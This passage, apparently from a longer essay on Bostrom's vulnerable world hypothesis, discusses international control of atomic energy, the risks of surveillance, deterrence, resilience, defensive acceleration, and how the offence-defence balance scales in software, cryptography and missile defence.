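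The American proposal began with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the State Department. It called for an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The report rejected a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors, concluding that inspection and "similar police-like methods" could not provide security on their own (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). Under the proposal, any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what its owners intended.

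Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the rest of the scheme. Countries could still do peaceful research and run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unusable in a bomb. The belief that fuel could be treated this way was mistaken. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no single state would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

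Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan, a financier whom Congress trusted but who knew little about atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan considerably tougher. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which would be swift and might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its uranium and other resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

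Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. That would have disarmed the only country with a bomb before anyone could check on the others. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, three years after the first Soviet test.

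Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Any sequence of steps would have given one side a temporary advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed more than Stalin thought safe, and he was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials did not want to give up theirs, and they felt little urgency because they doubted Soviet technical ability and expected their monopoly to last for years. The argument over the veto mattered little, because no Security Council vote could have stopped the other powers from going to war with a violator.

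The conflict between inspection and secrecy would be worse with the Panopticon. A tag on every weapons scientist and general would transmit military secrets all day. If each government monitored only its own people, other governments would have to trust it. If an international body did the monitoring, it would know every country's secrets. The plan's failure supports Bostrom's claim that states can fail to cooperate even when they recognise a grave danger, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would adopt his remedy.

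### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom draws a similar lesson from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other, and both could have reduced the risk by scrapping most of their warheads, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments take years to negotiate an agreement and set up institutions to enforce it, and by the time the last country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

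Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. That would provide the policing needed without constantly monitoring people in ordinary times.

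A government that inherited such a system could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials activated only with a warrant. The officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took power. If the chance that somebody seizes or abuses the system were 0.5 per cent each year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

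Bostrom's main answer is "structured transparency". The surveillance system could operate only with permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography could enforce some of these limits. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one during a panic, and that protection against Type-1 weapons might be worth some added risk of tyranny. He admits that the safeguards might fail, or that other governments might copy the surveillance without them.

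Divided control would probably stop a corrupt official, but not a government that could replace everyone who held a key. It also conflicts with the need for speed, because the more people who have to agree, the harder it is to start the system within an hour. An emergency rule could bypass them, but an aspiring dictator could use that rule too.

Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are alternatives, but he doesn't think it should be dismissed immediately. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic acts while leaving everyone at least as free and private as they are today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. Most existing surveillance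 has little outside oversight, and its operators rarely face real competition or share the work with people who have different motives.

Nielsen also observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, and that such companies have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. This is weak evidence about a system meant to stop attackers. As he notes, Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas Bostrom's freedom officers could send armed police. Competition would also be hard to arrange, because surveillance that people could opt out of, as they can leave a telephone company they distrust, would not catch the plotters.

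### Whether the remedy could be the greater danger

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could become a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that people could live better. He also says that one superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else would be sufficient for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, whether or not its rule was legitimate.

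Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear a similar outcome. They mainly reply to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat humanity's survival as a matter of security, but call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example of where such thinking may lead. In their view, whoever claims to protect humanity also decides who counts as humanity and what threatens it. People have often used violence in the name of civilization, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. A "global security elite" would then extend the existing hierarchy of nations. They also distinguish a threat, which has an identifiable source, from a risk, which is a condition that might make harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against the risk of a black ball would have no such end point because the risk is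 permanent.

Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, whose measures are meant to be in proportion to the danger. Even so, Hobson and Corry's question about who would be in charge remains. Bostrom wants the police to suppress only acts that nearly everybody condemns, but cameras installed to look for bombs could also be used to watch political meetings.

States also have a long record of mass killing. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok points out that states committed the human acts that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. He estimates that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government that killed the same share of its people as the Khmer Rouge would kill about 1.6 billion, well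 above the threshold. It would also have no neighbours to overthrow it, as Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979.

Tabarrok expects a global surveillance state to behave badly even if it sincerely wants to prevent catastrophe. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and block any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the best weapons for itself. Bostrom's sketch includes AI surveillance of everybody and perhaps a nuclear arsenal, and Tabarrok thinks the rulers would deliberately search the urn for black balls. A global state would have no foreign rivals, which removes one common reason for an arms race, but Tabarrok replies that civil wars have been among the deadliest conflicts in history.

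He also accuses Bostrom of confusing the power to solve a problem with the will to solve it. Existing governments could tax pollution within their own borders, yet many subsidise fossil fuels because the people who benefit are well organised. A world government would face the same pressures, with more layers of bureaucracy and voters who had even less influence. He still thinks international agreements on the most dangerous technologies could bring some easy gains. His argument is strongest against a permanent world state with unlimited powers, which Bostrom's general solution seems to need.

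Ćirković worries that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, heavier policing could produce more attackers, which would seem to justify still heavier policing. He recommends that Bostrom's proposals also include research into deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarianism.

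The novel illustrates this process but is not evidence of how common it is, and Ye's chief collaborator in the book is an American billionaire radicalised by environmental ideas rather than tyranny. If policing stops half of all attackers but the resentment it causes doubles their number, as many get through as before. If it stops 99 per cent, repression would have to multiply their number by a hundred to cancel the benefit. A half-effective police state is therefore the most likely to make things worse, and any country building a Panopticon would probably have to pass through that stage.

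Bostrom could answer that all these dangers belong in the overall assessment he left for others. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson approves of Bostrom's search for overlooked benefits of stronger governance but doubts that the assessment will be fair without an equally serious search for overlooked drawbacks. He also says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive.

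Hanson adapts a legal maxim to warn that "bad cases make bad law". Judges who change a rule to deal with one extreme case may make it worse for ordinary ones, and he thinks governments could make the same mistake by reorganising the world around an unlikely catastrophe. For every extreme scenario that would justify more governance, somebody can imagine another that would justify less, such as a permanent world tyranny, and nobody has a reliable way to compare their probabilities. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy world's reaction to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather improve how well governments govern before giving them much more power.

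## The case for acceptance

People who would not trust any government with a High-tech Panopticon can choose to let a dangerous technology spread and cope with what follows. Von Neumann, who thought there is no cure for progress, came close to this position. Its supporters disagree about what would keep civilization alive. Some rely on threats of retaliation, some on limiting the damage, and some on building protection faster than other people build weapons. Others expect nobody will ever invent something civilization could not survive.

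### Retaliation in place of a shield

The nuclear powers have lived without a practical defence against each other since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. None of them has a shield that could reliably stop a large missile attack, so each tries to prevent one by threatening to retaliate. Strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction when two enemies can each destroy the other even after being attacked first.

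The threat is credible only if some weapons would survive that first blow and could be fired back, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 98 per cent of them. The remaining 20 could still ruin 20 cities, which is probably enough to deter an attacker. If the attack would destroy all 1,000, the arsenal deters nobody, and its owner has a reason to fire it before losing it. Bostrom reports that before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers came to have secure forces, American plans leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis.

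Missile submarines did most to provide that security, and the alternatives had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. Hardened silos protect land-based missiles, but a country with enough of these missiles to be sure of retaliating may also have enough to destroy its rival's. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed missile launchers that moved by road, which made them harder to hit. Better sensors, drones and AI may now make hidden weapons easier to find, especially those of countries with small arsenals.

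The best evidence for deterrence is that hostile governments with tens of thousands of warheads never used them on one another, even without a world government. Scholars dispute how much of that was luck. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. A 50 per cent chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the end of the Cold War is about 1.6 per cent a year. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think the probability was always very low, and a single peaceful outcome is compatible with either view.

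Even if deterrence worked for the superpowers, it may not work on other attackers. A calculating attacker will hold back if the expected loss from retaliation, *qL*, is greater than the gain from attacking, *G*. Here *q* is the probability that the victim identifies the attacker and strikes back, and *L* is the loss if that happens. For a government that launches missiles from its own territory, *q* is close to 1 and *L* may be the whole country. Someone who secretly releases a pathogen might face a *q* of only 5 per cent, so *L* would have to be more than 20 times *G* to deter them. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and investigators took years to settle on a suspect. A government that guessed wrongly after a much worse attack might retaliate against an innocent country.

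For a person who wants to die, *L* is close to zero, so even the certainty of being identified does not deter them. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police were sure to catch every attacker. Threats can still deter a government that might supply such a person with plutonium, but they don't help against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, because the attacker needs no supplier.

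### Limiting the damage

If threats cannot prevent an attack, preparation may still reduce deaths. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, point out that early research on global catastrophes often equated risk with hazard, such as an asteroid or a changing climate, although the outcome also depends on how vulnerable people are when the hazard arrives. They adopt a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganise" while keeping essentially the same function.

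Cleaner air is a promising example, because it could slow an airborne disease that nobody has yet identified. Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, and an outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission by a factor of four. Tests that let infected people know within hours that they should stay at home might cut it by another factor of three, and a general strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. Together, these measures could reduce the reproduction number by a factor of 18.

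In a population without immunity, each case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people. Dividing the midpoint, 15, by a combined reduction factor of 18 gives about 0.8 new infections per case, so even measles would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction, and with a factor of 10 each case would infect 1.5 people and measles would keep spreading. His factors are rough guesses, and they may overlap, since filters at work make no difference when an infected person stays at home. Most diseases are much less contagious than measles, though, so even a smaller reduction would stop many outbreaks.

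Stockpiles of masks, medicines and food, and spare capacity in hospitals, factories and power grids, give people time to develop a vaccine or repair what an attack has broken. A few thousand people in an isolated refuge might save humanity from extinction, but they would barely change the number of deaths outside, so a refuge offers almost no protection against devastation in Bostrom's sense. None of these measures would do much for a city hit by a nuclear explosion.

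### The fragile world hypothesis

Resilience also depends on ordinary systems that people did not design for catastrophe. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that useful inventions can endanger civilization as they accumulate, even if nobody ever draws a black ball. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

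Manheim's simplest model is a system that fails if any one part fails. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*)…(1 − *Fₙ*). His example is farming. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the farm would have about a 3 per cent chance of failing. A modern farm may depend on satellite navigation, specialised chips, internet connections and remote servers. If it depends on 30 such things, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, its own chance of failing is 26 per cent.

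Spare capacity greatly reduces this risk. If each of the 30 parts has an independent and equally reliable backup, the farm fails only if a part and its backup fail together, and the chance of that is about 0.3 per cent. But the backups have to be independent. Carmakers had tried to guard against supply interruptions, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. In later research on manufacturing, health care and consumer goods, 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers shared a supplier further up the supply chain.

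Manheim argues that companies spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may also bring down its customers and their customers. Returning to simpler methods also gets harder as owners scrap old equipment and experienced workers retire. Moderate spending on reliability can even increase the danger, because rarer failures give engineers more time to build other systems on top of the weak one.

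Manheim's examples support the claim about hidden dependence better than the claim about inevitable collapse. Carmakers survived the pigment shortage, and engineers have designed computer networks to be robust. Manheim accepts that cheap ways of finding weaknesses, or enough inventions that favour robustness, would refute his hypothesis. He thinks the danger is probably not yet critical. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe related research that attributes global crises to the growing scale of human activity, closer connections and declining diversity.

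Even a weaker version of Manheim's argument is a problem for anyone who relies on resilience. A society might have plenty of masks and still starve because the software that directs food deliveries has failed. Police cannot prevent this kind of collapse, because it can happen without anyone intending it. He recommends more research on technologies that make systems robust, a public good that markets tend to neglect.

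### Building protection without central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build such protection deliberately and quickly. He calls his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Like advocates of differential technological development, he favours protective inventions, but he adds that protection must not depend on giving a central authority more power.

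In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives a political reason for joining the two aims. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest or by someone who poses as a protector and never leaves. He cites Bostrom's freedom tags as an extreme case of central control, and objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He says that government-funded research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

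Buterin would put more effort into protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting attackers. This has practical advantages over universal surveillance, because a town can install air filters without waiting for a treaty, and a later dictator cannot use them to find dissidents. As an example of success, he imagines a pandemic in 2042, after wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. People carry pocket devices that detect the new virus in the air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home after a positive test, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. The outcome of this illustration depends on the numbers he chose.

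His acceptance of technology has limits. Critics told him that if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, nobody will have time to build the defences. He considered this the most compelling objection to his programme, and in response he supported legal liability, possibly even for owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One design would make industrial AI hardware stop unless three international bodies renewed its permission every week. This would regulate AI through a choke point and give those bodies considerable central power for as long as the pause lasted.

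Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to make than to defend against. Buterin answers that even partial protection helps, since a powerful attacker who expects to fail may not try. This argument also relies on deterrence and has the same gap, because protecting nine-tenths of a city would not deter someone who would be satisfied with killing the other tenth.

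Mirror life is an even harder case. Buterin says his arguments about biological defence do not cover it, though he thinks the way to defend against it is intuitively clearer. The scientists who raised the alarm were far less hopeful. Filters might protect people indoors, but crops and forests could still die.

Decentralised protection can also shift power to the people who design and build it. Nielsen is uneasy that answering each technological danger with more technology has this effect. A town that owns its air filters, for example, may still depend on a few distant engineers to tell it whether they work.

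### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Some people accept new technologies because they do not expect a black ball. Nielsen calls the clearest version of this view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition.

Nielsen means his hypothesis as a rough converse of Bostrom's and sees a continuum of positions between them. Both can be true, because Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a comparable economic collapse, whereas Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished. If a weapon were certain to kill two billion people but could never end civilization, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. An optimist who rejects Bostrom's remedies therefore has to defend a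 stronger claim than Nielsen's.

The best argument for optimism is that knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. A civilization that gave up invention, for example, might never learn to deflect an asteroid that could destroy it. Almost everybody wants to survive, so protective research can draw on far more people and money than the few who want to cause destruction. On this view, slowing science would weaken the majority more than it would weaken those few.

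The argument also assumes that a defence is possible and that people will have time to build it. People had years to repair the damage from smog and ozone-thinning chemicals after it became visible. They would not get a second attempt at stopping a pathogen that killed billions in its first outbreak. If a dominant recipe for ruin exists, giving defenders a larger research budget would not help.

For most of his life, Nielsen held an unspoken belief in a friendly world. He thought societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only clearly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, while leaving basic research free. He thinks this made sense when causing even moderate destruction was very difficult, but the past century of science has made him doubt it. He also finds that many technology enthusiasts refuse to discuss the question, and so adopt the optimistic answer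 without having to defend it.

No ordinary experiment can settle whether the Friendly World Hypothesis is true. Inventing a cheap device that destroyed everyone would refute it in a sense, but would not prove that the invention had been nearly inevitable. People have to judge from indirect evidence, such as how often understanding nature has revealed unexpected power. Nielsen thinks fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons should make anyone cautious.

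### What acceptance costs

If a catastrophe has the same probability *r* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A government can easily ignore a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent during one term of office, but over a century the first comes to about 10 per cent and the second to about 63 per cent.

The total is much lower if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year but better protection halves it every decade. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then about 18 per cent. Acceptance is therefore easier to justify as a way of getting through a dangerous period than as a permanent policy, and that argument depends on the protection arriving.

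Devastation in Bostrom's sense can mean 1.2 billion deaths, so a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths a year. Road accidents kill roughly that many people worldwide each year, and it is about 2 per cent of all deaths. A technology that prevented more deaths than this might be worth the risk if nobody could get the same benefit more safely. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the technology would have to prevent more than 12 million deaths a year.

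Some technologies might bring enough benefit to justify accepting their risks. Bostrom describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which humanity is losing so much through ageing, avoidable suffering and natural dangers that waiting is very harmful. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably take a large risk to cure ageing sooner, while someone who also counts future generations would take a smaller one, particularly if the catastrophe might be extinction. The argument doesn't support accepting laser enrichment of uranium, whose main benefit would be slightly cheaper power.

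The comparison should also include lost liberty. Suppose the surveillance system described earlier, with its 39 per cent chance of abuse over a century, would remove the risk of catastrophe completely. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, building the system would replace a 10 per cent chance of devastation over the century with a 39 per cent chance of tyranny, and many people would refuse. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of devastation over the century would be 63 per cent, and refusal would be harder to justify unless the tyranny were likely to be as deadly or to last much longer. Nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to be sure which case applies.

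### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Whoever accepts such a technology also accepts its risks for people who had no part in the decision. In Bostrom's altered history of the Manhattan Project, its leaders might have accepted a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, even though ten more years of study would have settled the question. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a handful of officials would have accepted 23 million expected deaths on behalf of a world that did not know about the test. The real calculations were reassuring, but the report on them ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

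Nuclear deterrence distributes risk in a similar way. Nine governments hold the weapons, but smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that have never had nuclear weapons. People in those countries, such as farmers in Brazil, can't even vote against the policy, as citizens of a nuclear democracy can.

Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, because one person could then block anything, including a ban. Suppression also imposes risks on people who did not agree to them, such as a patient who dies because a government stopped a line of medical research. A more workable standard is that the people who decide should answer to those who would bear the harm, publish what they know about the danger, and choose a course that others can reverse. Acceptance often fails the last condition, since nobody can withdraw a recipe once it has spread.

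If a technology carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, an adult with 40 years left to live has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the catastrophe, and enjoys the technology's benefits throughout. Bostrom observes that many people would prefer an unavoidable disaster to happen after they and their loved ones are dead. A generation that thinks this way will find the technology easy to accept, because its descendants will bear most of the risk and people not yet born cannot hold anyone to account.

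## Whether defence catches up with attack

Regulators who delay attackers, and people who accept a dangerous technology and hope to survive it, are waiting for a defence. Whether one will come depends on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war have often treated this balance as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million should overcome $2 million.

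Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. They describe a conflict by a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*. They then increase *A* and *D* while keeping their ratio fixed. Growth in investment favours the attacker if *F* rises and the defender if it falls.

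A wall along half a border is almost useless, because an invader can walk round the end. Building the other half makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Germany got past the Maginot Line in 1940 because France had not extended these border fortifications along the Belgian frontier, apparently in part due to the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

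Their model of an invasion works similarly. Suppose a front has ten points, no more than one division can fight effectively at each, and attackers must outnumber defenders by two to one to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points and gets 1.2 divisions through after losses. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at each point and no attackers get through.

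The same pattern, in which growth helps first the attacker and then the defender, appears wherever four conditions hold. First, full protection at any one point stops an attack there. Second, the defender can eventually protect every point fully. Third, the attacker can find gaps at lower levels of spending. Fourth, the attack fails if it is stopped at every point, but achieves something if it gets through at any of them.

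### Software flaws

In computer security, the points to defend are flaws in programs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that this happens for at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

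| Chance *p* of finding each flaw | Average number of unrepaired flaws the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker knows at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the defender is only as safe as when both found 1 per cent, and is safer than that only if both find more than 99 per cent. Advocates of defensive acceleration are betting that defenders will pass the 99 per cent mark.

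The real figures could be better for the defender than the model's if both sides use similar AI tools, because they may then find the same flaws. They could also be worse, because the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas programmers add some with almost every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

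Defenders also have to install the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the prediction depends on companies investing in defence. Suppose a hospital's systems have 100 flaws and both sides find 99.9 per cent of them, but the hospital installs only nine in ten of the repairs. The attacker can then use about ten of the flaws, on average, instead of the 0.1 that would remain if the hospital installed every repair. Publishing a repair can also increase the risk to a hospital that hasn't installed it, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes.

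In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about this problem. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their warning that organisations have only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter also says that AI already helps defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Its warning is a forecast, and some signatories sell the tools they want defenders to use. Still, the letter fits the middle of the table, where both sides are improving quickly and attackers gain more.

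### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Sometimes a defence already exists but takes years to install. Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

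The statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. An attacker who learned the method could use it against every system that had not yet switched to the new standards, whereas defenders can install those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Secrecy therefore does defenders fairly little harm in this case, although it may leave a hospital's engineers unsure which systems to replace first.

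Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Many other organisations have less money, fewer engineers and older machines. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat", while the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both assessments could be right if nobody hostile has found the weaknesses yet.

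Switching cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The statement does not specify whether the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted messages. If they do, a spy could store copies now and read them after learning the method. If a secret must last *x* years and the system takes *y* years to replace, messages sent just before the switch are safe only if no attacker obtains the method within the next *x* + *y* years. For medical records that must stay private for 25 years, on a system that takes five years to replace, that period is 30 years. Replacing the system in one year would only reduce it to 26.

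AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and they argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Anthropic had published other results openly that July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because engineers were still moving to new methods and could learn which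 ones to trust. His exception was if AI broke all of them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) treats such decisions as a question of whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It draws on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted software with war. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and outsiders can help fix them. An army does not publish maps of its minefields, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

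Whether defence catches up after information is published depends on whether attackers would have learned it anyway and on how quickly defenders can use it. When Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, vaccine designers started work within days, and attackers learned little of use because the virus was already spreading. Instructions for making a virus more contagious would help an attacker immediately, while a new vaccine would take months at best.

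### Missiles and the cost of one leak

A missile defence has to destroy each missile separately, whereas a single software patch can fix a flaw in every copy of a program. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, each interceptor hits its target with probability *P*. If an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship and the defender fires *k* interceptors at each missile, the average number that get through is *A*(1 − *P*)ᵏ. With one interceptor per missile and a *P* of 90 per cent, an average of 10 missiles out of 100 get through, and 100 out of 1,000. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides grow in proportion. The defender could reverse this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

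A single nuclear warhead can destroy a city, so the defender may need to stop every one. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack, a defence must have about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one (the hundredth root of 0.9).

The American system for intercepting long-range missiles in mid-flight scored 12 hits in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023, or 57 per cent, according to figures in Asia Times. At that rate the defence would need nine interceptors for each of the 100 warheads, or 900, and the United States has 44. A small attack is more manageable, since eight interceptors for each of five warheads would give a more than 99 per cent chance of stopping all five.

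These sums assume that each interceptor hits or misses independently, but a good decoy might fool all of them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog critical of the programme, notes in its *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) that no test up to 2021 had included complex countermeasures or several missiles at once. The decoys looked quite different from the target, and engineers had programmed the differences into the sensors beforehand. The record is better for all American systems that destroy missiles by collision, including shorter-range ones, with the Missile Defense Agency counting 92 successes in 112 attempts (82 per cent) by 2021. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists a more demanding test in fiscal year 2024, in which the navy's Aegis system faced a medium-range missile with countermeasures.

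War has since tested some of these shorter-range systems much harder. CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* reports estimates from the think tank JINSA for the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. About 8 per cent of Iranian missiles got through in the first week, 16 per cent in the second half and 25 per cent on the last day. As the war went on, Iran used more sophisticated missiles and aimed more often at cities, where the defences were weaker. In the larger war that began in February 2026, defenders intercepted over 90 per cent of Iranian missiles and drones, according to a JINSA report cited in Fox News' *More than 90% of Iranian missiles intercepted*.

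Obering (2026) argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that hundreds and perhaps thousands more people would have died without these defences. That is plausible, because the missiles carried conventional explosives and each interception reduced the harm. But if 100 nuclear missiles had met the same defence, about ten would have got through.

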